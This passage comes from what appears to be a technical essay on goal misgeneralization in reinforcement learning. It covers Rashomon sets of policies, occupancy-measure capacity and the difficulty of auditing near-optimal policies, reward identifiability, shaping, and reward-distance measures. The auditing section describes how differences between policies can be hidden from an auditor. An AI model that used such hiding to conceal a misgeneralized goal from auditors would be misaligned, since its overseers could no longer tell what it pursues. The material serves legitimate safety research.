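| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

At seven jobs, policies that had been indistinguishable ranged from certain failure to certain success. The number of completed jobs is one of the inputs, so a taxi that has finished five jobs and still has more to do is in a state that did not exist in the original task. (Whether these failures concern what the taxis pursue, or only how well they drive, is a separate matter.)

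The experiment supports the claim that policies with identical behaviour in one environment can differ in another, which is weaker than Gross and colleagues' conclusion that the internal differences show up when the environment changes. Many of the 82 networks had the same ranking as at least one other, but Gross and colleagues do not report how such pairs did on longer tasks. If these pairs diverged as much as networks with different rankings, the ranking would not capture the internal difference that caused the divergence.

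Oddly, their definition also prevents two policies with the same behaviour and the same ranking from both belonging to the set, so someone has to pick one of them.

### Covering the near-best policies

Shihab and colleagues keep the tolerance ε on return, and measure how much the near-best policies in a chosen class differ by comparing their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of a state s and an action a:

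d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ × (probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. In the corridor, with the coin in cell 5 and γ = 0.9, an agent that always goes right spends 0.1 of its discounted time going right from cell 3 and 0.09 going right from cell 4. It spends the remaining 0.81 pushing right in cell 5. Each move from cell 4 or 5 ends at the coin and earns 1, so the return is (0.09 + 0.81) / 0.1 = 9, as before.

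The same calculation works for any reward that depends on the state and the action, so two policies with the same occupancy measure in an environment earn the same return there under every such reward function, including the designers'.

Shihab and colleagues measure the distance between two occupancy measures by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. It is 0 if the measures are identical and 1 if the policies never take the same action in the same state. A 6-by-6 grid has 252 shortest paths between opposite corners. Of the other 251, only one is within 0.2 of the path that goes all the way right and then down, and 15 are within 0.5, so most of these equally good routes are far from it.

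To measure the whole set, they ask how many balls it takes to cover it. A ball contains every occupancy measure within a fixed distance of its centre, and they set this distance to 1/H, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. If N is the smallest number of balls that covers all the near-best policies, then

occupancy Rashomon capacity = log₂ N.

A capacity of 3 bits means that eight balls are needed, or roughly that there are eight distinguishable ways to do well. Near-copies of one policy fit into the same ball, so they do not increase the capacity. Unlike the Rashomon volume, the capacity does not require a prior over the class of models, but it still depends on the distance, the radius and the class of policies. Shihab and colleagues stress that a wider class can raise it.

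The two definitions give opposite results for the same policies. All 82 successful taxi networks have the same occupancy measure in the five-job task, so a set of these networks has zero capacity, but Gross and colleagues could draw a Rashomon set with many members from them. In the grid, the policy that goes right first and the one that goes down first both belong to the near-best set of Shihab and colleagues, but Gross and colleagues would not put both in the same Rashomon set because they behave differently.

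### Large sets that are easy to audit

Shihab and colleagues developed the capacity as a tool for studying auditing, where an auditor must identify which of many near-best policies a developer has deployed. In their simplest setting, the auditor can name any state and learn exactly how the policy would act there. The audit succeeds if the auditor's estimate of the occupancy measure is within 1/H of the true one.

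The number of queries an auditor needs depends on how much each answer reveals, as well as on the size of the set. An 8-by-8 grid has 3,432 shortest paths between opposite corners, but the auditor can find the policy's path with 14 queries by asking for its move in the starting cell and then in each cell it reaches. As the grid gets wider, the number of paths grows exponentially, while the number of queries grows linearly.

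For a hard case, Shihab and colleagues construct an environment that sends the agent at random down one of M branches. The reward is the same everywhere, so every policy is optimal. Each of the M policies in the audited class takes an unusual action on one branch of its own and behaves like the others everywhere else. A query about a branch therefore reveals only whether it is the right one. After n queries, the auditor has found the branch with probability n/M, and otherwise has to guess among the remaining M − n, so the chance of success is at most

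n/M + (M − n)/M × 1/(M − n) = (n + 1)/M.

With 1,024 branches, an auditor needs 921 queries for a 90 per cent chance of success, even though this set is smaller than the set of paths in the grid. A large capacity therefore makes an audit hard only if the differences between policies are also well hidden.

Even after the easy audit's 14 queries, the auditor knows the policy's move in only 14 of the 63 grid cells that require one. The audit counts as a success because the policy never enters the other 49 cells when it starts from the usual corner.

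### States that training never reaches

If a policy never reaches a state, its occupancy measure is zero there, whatever action the policy would take. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore ask the auditor to identify only the occupancy measure, not the full policy. This is reasonable for auditing behaviour in a fixed environment, but it seriously limits the comparison with goal misgeneralization, because goals that led to the same behaviour in training can lead to different behaviour in states that training never reached.

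In the corridor, the 128 policies that tie for the best training return all go right in cells 3, 4 and 5, so they have the same occupancy measure in training and the capacity of the set is zero. But when the coin is in cell 1 and the agent again starts in cell 3, these policies behave in six different ways.

| Behaviour with the coin in cell 1 | Policies | Coin reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to cell 1 and stays | 16 | 9 |
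| Goes to cell 1, then moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 | 16 | 4.7 |
| Moves back and forth between cells 3 and 2 | 32 | 0 |
| Moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 | 32 | 0 |
| Goes to cell 5, then moves back and forth between cells 5 and 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Goes to cell 5 and stays | 16 | 0 |

The occupancy measures of these six behaviours are far apart, so covering them at the same radius takes six balls, or about 2.6 bits. The first and last rows contain the policies that a coin-seeking agent and an agent that seeks the right end would follow. A measurement in the training environment would not distinguish these two policies from each other, or from many policies that appear to pursue neither goal.

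States that training rarely reaches also count for little. At a discount factor of 0.99, the radius of each ball is 0.01. If two policies differ only in levels that make up 0.5 per cent of training, their occupancy measures are at most 0.005 apart, so a single ball can cover both even if they do completely different things in those levels. The consistency measure used by Hussing and colleagues is similarly limited because it averages over the states that the trained policies visit. Their cheetah agents might still act differently on ground that none of them had encountered.

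The definition of a Rashomon set still applies to policies. Return can replace loss, the class and the tolerance keep their roles, and the capacity is a better measure of size than a count of policies. The usual measures of disagreement work less well, because good performance no longer limits how much two members of the set can differ, even in training, and a difference may be harmless. Measuring disagreement outside training requires choosing test environments, as it does for classifiers, and also deciding how to compare policies in them.

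One could record every policy's action in the same list of states, which is closest to how Marx and colleagues compare classifiers. With the coin in cell 1, this would find 32 different sets of actions for the corridor's five cells. But many of these differences are in cells that the policies would never enter from the usual start, and running the policies produces only six different courses of behaviour. Running them has its own drawback, since if a policy turns the wrong way at the first step, the run doesn't show what it would have done near the coin.

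## Different reward functions behind the same behaviour

Two different classifiers give different answers to at least one input, and two different policies choose differently in at least one state, even if neither agent ever enters it. But two reward functions can assign different numbers to every step an agent might take and still rank all its policies in the same order. If each goal is modelled as a reward function, a Rashomon set of goals would therefore contain a vast number of duplicates, and its size would be a poor measure of how many different things an agent might pursue.

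### Working backwards from behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning met this problem early. They try to infer an agent's reward function from its policy and from how its environment works. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal for R if and only if, for every action a,

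(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_a is the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes action a, and P_π is the same table for the actions π chooses. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the return from each state if the agent follows π. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the action π chooses leads to states worth at least as much as those a leads to. Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible goal set applies the same kind of condition, but only in the states the agent visited in training.

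Because the inequalities are linear, any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. This is why every mixture of the coin and right-end goals fitted the corridor training. A constant reward is always a solution too, since it makes every policy optimal.

Amin and Singh point out that no amount of observation can rule out a constant reward. An agent with a constant reward may do anything, including what a coin-seeker would do, so a method that always recognized such agents would have to misjudge some real coin-seekers. They therefore require a method to give the right answer only when the true reward is not constant. Another solution is to assume the agent sometimes takes each of its best actions. An agent that always goes right then cannot have a constant reward, because an agent with a constant reward would sometimes go left.

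### Rescaling and shaping

Positive rescaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every return by that number too, so the ranking of policies stays the same, just as a list of prices has the same order in dollars or cents.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, and change the reward for a step from s to s′ to

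R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run, the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second step, discounted by γ, subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions.

We can check this in the corridor with the coin in cell 5 and γ = 0.9. Let the potentials in cells 1 to 5 be 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. The next table gives the shaped reward for each move, and the return if the agent makes that move and then acts optimally. Each entry gives the value for moving left, then the value for moving right.

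| Cell | Shaped reward for the move | Return under the coin reward | Return under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5, −14 | 6.56, 7.29 | −43.44, −42.71 |
| 2 | 5, −13 | 6.56, 8.10 | −33.44, −31.90 |
| 3 | 6, −12 | 7.29, 9.00 | −22.71, −21.00 |
| 4 | 7, −10 | 8.10, 10.00 | −11.90, −10.00 |
| 5 | 8, 0 | 9.00, 10.00 | −1.00, 0.00 |

Shaping has changed all ten rewards, and in every cell the immediate reward is now higher for going left. Going right is still optimal everywhere, by the same margin as before. From cell 3, an agent that always goes left gets 6 and then 5, then loses 5 at every step against the left wall. Its return is −30, compared with −21 for an agent that always goes right. Under the coin reward, the two returns were 0 and 9, so shaping lowered each by 30, the potential of the starting cell.

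The coin and right-end rewards are the opposite case, since they are equal throughout training but lead to different behaviour once the coin moves. The numerical difference between two reward functions is therefore a poor guide to whether they represent different goals.

Shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the environment's transitions are. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1999 proof that no other addition to the reward has this guarantee. For any other addition, there is some environment and some original reward for which none of the optimal policies remains optimal.

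Adding a constant to every reward is a form of shaping when runs never end, because giving every state the same potential has this effect. When runs do end, the potential must be zero in the final state, so adding a constant may change which behaviour is best. In the corridor, if reaching the coin ended the run, adding 1 to each step's reward would make going to the coin worth 2.8 and avoiding it forever worth 10.

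### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows how much ambiguity about the reward function remains even with unlimited data. For each kind of data, it identifies the changes to the reward function that would leave the data exactly the same.

Demonstrations by an optimal agent constrain the reward function least. One can pick any value for each state, give the best action there the reward that produces this value, and give every other action any reward that makes it worth less. In the corridor, one can choose the five state values freely, and the rewards for the five other actions have only an upper limit.

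An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward function than an optimal agent. Skalse and colleagues consider a Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses better actions more often, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in return. In cell 3, going right is better by 1.71, so with a sensitivity of 1 the agent goes right about 85 per cent of the time. In cell 1 the difference is 0.73, and it goes right 67 per cent of the time. Doubling all the rewards would raise the figure for cell 3 to 97 per cent. An observer who knows exactly how the agent errs can therefore work out the size of each difference from how often the agent chooses each action.

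Such demonstrations still cannot reveal shaping, or a change that Skalse and colleagues call redistribution. When an action can have several outcomes, only the average reward over them affects the expected return. Redistribution raises the reward for one outcome and lowers it for another while keeping this average the same.

The other main kind of data comes from people who compare two runs, or parts of runs, and choose the better one. Their mistakes are informative too. If their errors follow the Boltzmann model, again with a sensitivity of 1, they prefer a return of 9 to a return of 8 about 73 per cent of the time, and to a return of 5 about 98 per cent of the time. People who never erred would choose the 9 every time, so their choices would reveal only the order of the returns.

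| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the actions of an optimal agent | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| All the actions of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Shaping and redistribution |
| Comparisons of parts of runs, with Boltzmann errors | Changes to steps that are impossible in the environment |
| Comparisons of whole runs, with Boltzmann errors | Changes to steps the agent can never reach, and shaping with equal potentials in all starting states |
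| Comparisons of parts of runs, without errors | Rescaling and changes to impossible steps, plus some other order-preserving changes in certain environments |

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward function will be used. Skalse and colleagues call it harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data would give the same result. Almost all the kinds of data they study are good enough for computing an optimal policy and running it in the same environment.

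Error-free comparisons are the exception, because they give only the order of outcomes, which is not enough to determine the best choice when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose each run is a single step that leads to one of three prizes, and people rank A above B and B above C. The rewards for C, B and A could be 0, 1 and 1.5, or 0, 1 and 10. An agent choosing between B for certain and an even chance of A or C should take B under the first set of rewards, where the gamble is worth 0.75 on average, but should gamble under the second, where the gamble is worth 5.

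### Rewards that separate in new environments

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the environment changes, and ambiguity about which reward function the agent has learned may then no longer be harmless. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, as it should, until A becomes unreachable. It then goes to C, the user's least favourite.

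Changing how reliably actions work can have a similar effect. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions on a 3-by-3 grid, one of which includes a penalty of 4 for falling off a cliff. Both have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds, but if the agent may slip, the agent with the cliff penalty accepts a penalty of 1 for a detour that keeps it away from the edge.

Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can cause much worse problems. Suppose the move right from cell 4 reaches the coin with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. A reward of 1 for reaching the coin and 0 for slipping averages 0.8, as does a reward of −20 for reaching the coin and 84 for slipping. Every policy has the same expected return under both rewards on this floor, but once the floor is no longer slippery, an agent with the second reward never steps onto the coin.

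Their theorem generalizes the example. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward function that is equivalent to the true one in the first can have any average rewards in the second. The result would not hold for a reward that depends only on the current state and action, because it requires that the reward can vary with the outcome of a step. They add that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward's values in the second depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. The corridor with the moved coin is such a case.

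The same effect can help an observer, because watching an agent in several environments can distinguish reward functions that explain its behaviour equally well in one. In an example by Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a cell x. Only x may be rewarding, or a cell y on the way may also have a smaller reward. Moving the walls shows that y is also rewarding, because the agent goes to y in one new maze and, in another, prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent stays where it arrives and its discount factor is 0.9, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 shows that the reward at y is at least 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, of the reward at x.

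Amin and Singh also describe how an experimenter with complete control over where actions lead could learn about an agent's rewards. The experimenter first has the agent choose between many pairs of states at once, then repeats this with the chosen states until only the best is left. The worst state can be found in the same way. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows where that state's reward lies between the two extremes. With 100 states, it takes about seven rounds to find the best state and ten rounds of gambles to determine every other reward to within a thousandth of the range. The experimenter can't detect whether the rewards have been rescaled or had a constant added, but neither change affects behaviour in this setting, where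 runs do not end.

Observing behaviour in two environments can be enough to identify the reward if the agent's choices are slightly random. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that get a bonus for varying their actions. How often such an agent takes an action depends on the action's immediate reward and on the value of the state it leads to, and the observer sees only the combined effect. If a second agent has the same reward but a different discount factor, or its actions have different results, the two parts combine differently. Cao and colleagues prove that someone who observes both agents can usually work out the reward up to a constant.

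Watching the agent in a second environment fails to identify its reward function if the two environments are too similar. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this happens when shaping the original reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can give the same new reward function. The original and new rewards then both fit everything the observer has seen.

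Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a computable test. When there are two actions and only the discount factor differs, the reward is identifiable unless the states can be given values, not all equal, for which both actions always lead to the same value. In the corridor, left and right from cell 1 lead to cells 1 and 2, so these two must have the same value. From cell 2 they lead to cells 1 and 3, and continuing in this way makes all five values equal. Two discount factors are therefore enough to identify the reward, as long as the coin stays in cell 5.

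If the state also includes the coin's cell, which can be 1 or 5, the reward is no longer identifiable. We can assign the value 0 to every state with the coin in cell 5 and 7 to every state with the coin in cell 1, and both actions still lead to equal values because the agent cannot move the coin. Rolland and colleagues prove that any variable that changes independently of the agent makes full identification impossible, however many agents we observe. The remaining ambiguity is harmless here because an extra reward whenever the coin is in cell 1 does not affect the agent's decisions.

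Rolland and colleagues therefore also test whether every reward that fits the observed environments would produce an optimal agent in a particular new one, which is a weaker requirement than identifying the reward. In a grid where wind pushes the agent about, they could never identify the reward. But after they had observed agents under four wind patterns, any reward that fitted those observations would produce an optimal agent under new patterns.

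Restricting the class of rewards also helps identify the reward. In a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, the identification test required a matrix of rank 799, but the matrix had rank 552. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they could recover it exactly.

Adding walls, making the floor slippery or changing the discount factor could not distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the right end while the coin stays in cell 5. An observer has to see what the agent does when the coin is somewhere else.

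### Small errors and large losses

Shaping can make a reward function look very wrong even though it is equivalent to the true one. A reward function that looks almost right can also lead to very bad behaviour. This matters when developers fit a reward function to data and then train an agent on it.

Suppose a learned reward for the corridor equals the coin reward, except that it also gives 2 for each step that ends in cell 1. If one in 1,000 steps in the data ends there, the average error is 0.002. But an agent trained on this reward can get 18 by going left and only 9 by going right, so it goes left and never reaches the coin. If fewer steps in the data ended in cell 1, the average error would be smaller, but the agent would still lose the entire coin reward of 9.

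In the mazes with rare counterexamples, the proxy goal did little harm in training because it mattered in few levels. Here, the agent's own choices determine how often it meets the error, so that protection is missing. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *STARC* to judging a learned reward on a test set. High accuracy applies only to the mix of steps in that set, and optimizing the reward changes the mix.

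Gleave and colleagues used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward function and a policy together, in a simulated maze where a point has to get around a wall to a goal. In two versions of the method, the policies trained alongside the reward functions scored −5.4 and −5.1 on the true reward, about the same as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). Policies trained from scratch on the finished reward functions scored only −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards were apparently reasonable for the steps the original policies took but poor for other steps that a new policy tried.

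Low loss on reward data is therefore a bad criterion for including a goal in a Rashomon set. It would exclude the shaped coin reward, which expresses the intended goal with different numbers, and include the faulty reward that leads the agent to cell 1.

### Distances between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues developed a better comparison, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first puts each reward function into a standard form that removes any shaping:

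C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently. If shaping has raised the reward for steps into s′, it has lowered the rewards for steps out of s′ to match, and the averages cancel the two changes. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of steps:

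EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rescaling, because correlation does.

The distance between the coin and right-end rewards depends on which steps are used to compare them. If the collection includes only steps with the coin in cell 5, the two rewards are identical and their distance is 0. If it gives equal weight to both moves in all ten states, each reward is 1 in two of the ten states where a step can end, with one state in common, so their correlation is 0.375 and their distance is about 0.56. The shaped coin reward is at distance 0 from the coin reward in both cases.

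To test this weakness, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for the maze with the wall. It equals the true reward except near one remote place, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared it with two learned rewards, one fitted to reward labels and one to comparisons of runs. The table shows the distances of these rewards from the true reward, and the last column gives the true return of policies trained on each reward.

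| Reward | Distance, steps from random moves | Distance, steps from an expert | Distance, steps from both | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage seemed closer to the true reward than either learned reward when the steps came only from random moves or only from the expert. Only a mixture of the two showed that this was misleading, because the expert gets around the wall and the random moves then stray from the path. Mirage is an artificial case, and EPIC ranked the learned rewards consistently regardless of which steps it used. But anyone looking for a proxy goal faces the same difficulty, because the proxy may differ from the intended goal only in places that no one has thought to include.

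EPIC also compares rewards on more steps than are relevant to any particular environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's standard form evaluates learned rewards on steps outside their training data, where those rewards are inaccurate. It proposes a distance called DARD that takes the environment's transitions into account.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also use these transitions. They remove the effects of redistribution as well as shaping, and then rescale. The distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the distance is small, switching to a policy that scores higher under one reward function can never lower the score under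 the other by much. If it is large, some such switch lowers it a lot. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

Requiring two reward functions to rank all policies the same way is stricter than requiring them to have the same best policy. If the user prefers A, then B, then C, and the learned reward swaps B and C, the two have the same best policy while A is available, but their STARC distance is above zero. The stricter standard is useful for comparing goals because a change in the environment may remove the best option. It does not help with states that the agent cannot reach, which STARC leaves out, so the coin and right-end goals are at distance zero in the training corridor.

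### Counting groups of goals

To count goals correctly, we must first group equivalent reward functions, and we must state the range of environments in which they have to be equivalent. For example, we could define six reward functions for the corridor: the coin reward, ten times the coin reward, the shaped coin reward, the right-end reward, the right-end reward plus 5 at every step, and a constant reward.

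| Rule for counting two reward functions as the same goal | Number of goals |
|---|---|
| Same numbers | 6 |
| Same order of policies with the coin in cell 5 | 2 |
| Same order of policies with the coin in cell 5 or cell 1 | 3 |

With the coin in cell 5, only the constant reward differs from the others. Over the wider range, the coin reward differs from the right-end reward, but the rescaled and shaped versions are still duplicates. In classification, such duplicates arise only when different parameters produce the same predictions, and the usual measures of disagreement automatically exclude them.

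Grouping goals may still leave infinitely many groups. The earlier mixed goals, which give weight w to the coin and 1 − w to the right end, are an example. With the coin in cell 1, if random policies are included, each value of w ranks the policies differently and so forms its own group. If only the best move in each cell matters, there are six groups, apart from exact ties. If the agent always starts in cell 3, there are two, with the boundary at w = 0.5. One could also choose a radius and count how many balls of that radius are needed to cover all the goals, as Shihab and colleagues do for policies.

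Two goals can also be close together without being equally safe. Goals with w = 0.49 and w = 0.51 are close, and an agent with either would lose only 0.18 by its own standard if it behaved like an agent with the other. But from cell 3, the first agent goes to the right end and earns nothing from the coin, while the second goes to the coin and earns the full 9. For goal misgeneralization, the relevant measure of conflict is therefore the loss on the intended goal in each situation within the stated range.

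## Separating what an agent wants from what it can do

A coin-seeking agent earns nothing from the coin if it falls into a pit on the way. Most of the goals compared so far were paired with a perfect planner, so any lost reward was due to the goal. A trained agent can lose reward because its goal is wrong or because it pursues the right goal badly, and its training score combines the two losses.

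### Two runners with the same score

Suppose every level of a game like CoinRun has one difficult jump, and an agent scores 1 if it touches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. The coin is at the right-hand end in 97 per cent of training levels. Agent A seeks the coin wherever it is but fails 3 per cent of its jumps. Agent B runs to the right-hand end and never fails a jump, so it scores 0 only when the coin is elsewhere. Both average 0.97 in training, but moving the coin away from the right-hand end in more levels would lower B's average and not A's.

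| Levels | Runner A | Runner B |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Coin always elsewhere | 0.97 | 0 |
| Coin as in training, ten jumps per level | 0.74 | 0.97 |

A designer worried about misplaced coins would want to keep A and exclude B, but no tolerance does this, because both have a shortfall of 0.03. The tolerance limits only the combined loss. If an agent runs to the right-hand end, fails a share f of its jumps and meets a misplaced coin in a share α of levels, it scores

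(1 − f)(1 − α),

so its shortfall is roughly f + α. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.03, such an agent can fail about 2 per cent of its jumps and stay in the set. If it never fails a jump, it stays in the set until α exceeds 0.03. At a fixed tolerance, greater skill therefore leaves more room for a wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a lack of capability, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one risks only accidents.

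A similar distinction exists among classifiers. One classifier might make its errors at random while another makes all of them on skin lesions without ink marks, and only the second would become much less accurate if the marks disappeared. But a classifier only has to give an answer, and "detects ink well" and "detects cancer badly" describe the same mapping from pictures to answers. An agent must also reach its target, so an experimenter can move the target without changing the obstacles, or change the obstacles without moving the target. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward. They note that in supervised learning it is unclear even whether adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) exploit a fault in the network or a real feature of the data.

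### Behaviour fixes only a pair

The example stated what each runner wanted and how well it could jump. An observer sees only the runs and has to infer both. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem for people, whose choices often fail to serve their own aims. It treats a planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

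Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-line proof uses the planner that returns π whatever the reward. So if the planner is unrestricted, every reward function fits every agent perfectly, and a Rashomon set of goals contains the whole class of reward functions even at zero tolerance.

Suppose an agent in the corridor always goes right, whether the coin is in cell 5 or cell 1. Each pair below produces exactly this policy. The last column shows what the agent would do from cell 3, with the coin in cell 1, if it kept that pair's reward function but became a perfect planner.

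| Planner | Reward function | With perfect planning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes return | 1 for each step that ends in cell 5 | Goes right |
| Goes right whatever the reward | 1 for each step that ends at the coin | Goes left to the coin |
| Goes right whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move right | Goes right |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move right | Goes left |
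| Minimizes return | −1 for each step that ends in cell 5 | Stays out of cell 5 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the third, fourth and fifth rows degenerate pairs. One puts all the information about the agent into the planner and leaves the goal empty. The other two put it all into the reward function, which just lists the agent's moves. The last row reverses both signs of the first.

More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer knows the whole policy and the environment. The ambiguity between the coin and the right-hand end was milder, since moving the coin could resolve it for a perfect planner. The choice of pair does not affect predictions while the policy stays the same, but it matters when the policy changes, for instance because the agent gets more training or because someone trains a second agent on the inferred reward. For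 the second case, they cite a result that, whatever the second agent does, some reward function compatible with the evidence gives it at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have.

### Simplicity leaves a tie

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't exclude the degenerate ones. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

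Suppose the shortest program that outputs a planner and reward function compatible with the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits. A slightly longer program can run it, apply the planner to the reward function to get the policy, and then output a planner that always returns that policy and a reward of zero. If the extra instructions take 50 bits, this degenerate pair needs at most 1,050. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds similarly little length, so an agent that wants the coin and plans well is hardly simpler than one that hates the coin and always chooses the plan that is worst by its own reward. The lengths depend on the programming language, and one could contrive a language that favours the right pair, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable language can express these operations briefly.

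They also conjecture that for people the sensible pairs are much more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of such a person has to include the size of this bias and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

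This seems right for people but less convincing for Runner A. "Seeks the coin and fails 3 per cent of its jumps" is a short description, and may well be as short as any other. The candidate goals would then be nearly tied on simplicity, so simplicity could not reliably pick out the true one.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which observation alone cannot supply. Most methods already make one by assuming that the agent is optimal, or that its mistakes are random and become rarer the more reward they lose. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes making the planner more realistic either by adding detail by hand or by learning the planner from data. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with biases such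 as short-sighted planning.

Runner A's mistakes, as described, can fairly be modeled as random. But if A always failed at one kind of jump, an observer who assumed random mistakes might conclude that A disliked whatever lay on the other side.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how wrong the inferred reward can be when the assumed planner differs from the real one. Misjudging how sensitive a Boltzmann-rational agent is to differences in return is harmless, because the inferred rewards have the wrong scale but still rank all policies correctly. But an error in the discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward very wrong.

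Suppose an agent in the corridor wants the coin in cell 5, has a discount factor of 0.85, and always goes right. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 may accept the shaped coin reward from the earlier example, with potentials from 50 down to 10, because going right is optimal for that reward at 0.9. But at 0.85, going left is better under the same reward. From cell 3, always going left returns −13.8, compared with −20.5 for always going right. If the observer had assumed 0.851, potentials 50 times as large would have had the same effect.

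Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about where actions lead. They also show that tiny changes in the observed policy can correspond to very different rewards. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with a sensitivity of 1 chooses between two options. If it values the first option more by 0.01, it chooses that option about 50.25 per cent of the time. If it values the second more by 0.01, it chooses the first about 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer who saw a few thousand choices could easily get the preference backwards. The mistake would matter little here, because the agent values the options almost equally. But considering only large rewards doesn't solve the problem, since most of a large reward function can consist of shaping, which leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

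These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate suggest that considering a narrower class of reward functions might avoid them, provided the class contains the true reward function. In the corridor, assuming the wrong discount factor would not mislead an observer who considered only the coin and the right end as possible goals.

Developers know more about a trained agent than an economist knows about a shopper, because they chose its network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues mention a planner that would use this knowledge, though they consider it intractable in practice. It would involve training agents to pursue each candidate goal and recording how they behave. If networks trained to pursue the coin usually failed 3 per cent of the time, that failure rate would count as normal for a coin-seeker. The training levels would also have to vary enough to separate pursuing the coin from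 running to the right-hand end. In CoinRun, networks trained on the coin reward with every coin at the right-hand end learn to run there whether or not the coin is present, so a planner based on those networks would explain Runner B as an ordinary coin-seeker.

### Agents and devices

The formal test for goal misgeneralization also depends on an assumed planner. The test comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turns a distinction by the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a calculation. We can explain a system by how it works or by what it is trying to achieve, and sometimes one explanation is much simpler. Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does. For the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is a far shorter explanation than a full description of its weights, while a thermostat is a borderline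 case.

Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds of explanation equal prior probability. If M_agent and M_device are the average probabilities that each kind assigns to the observed actions, then

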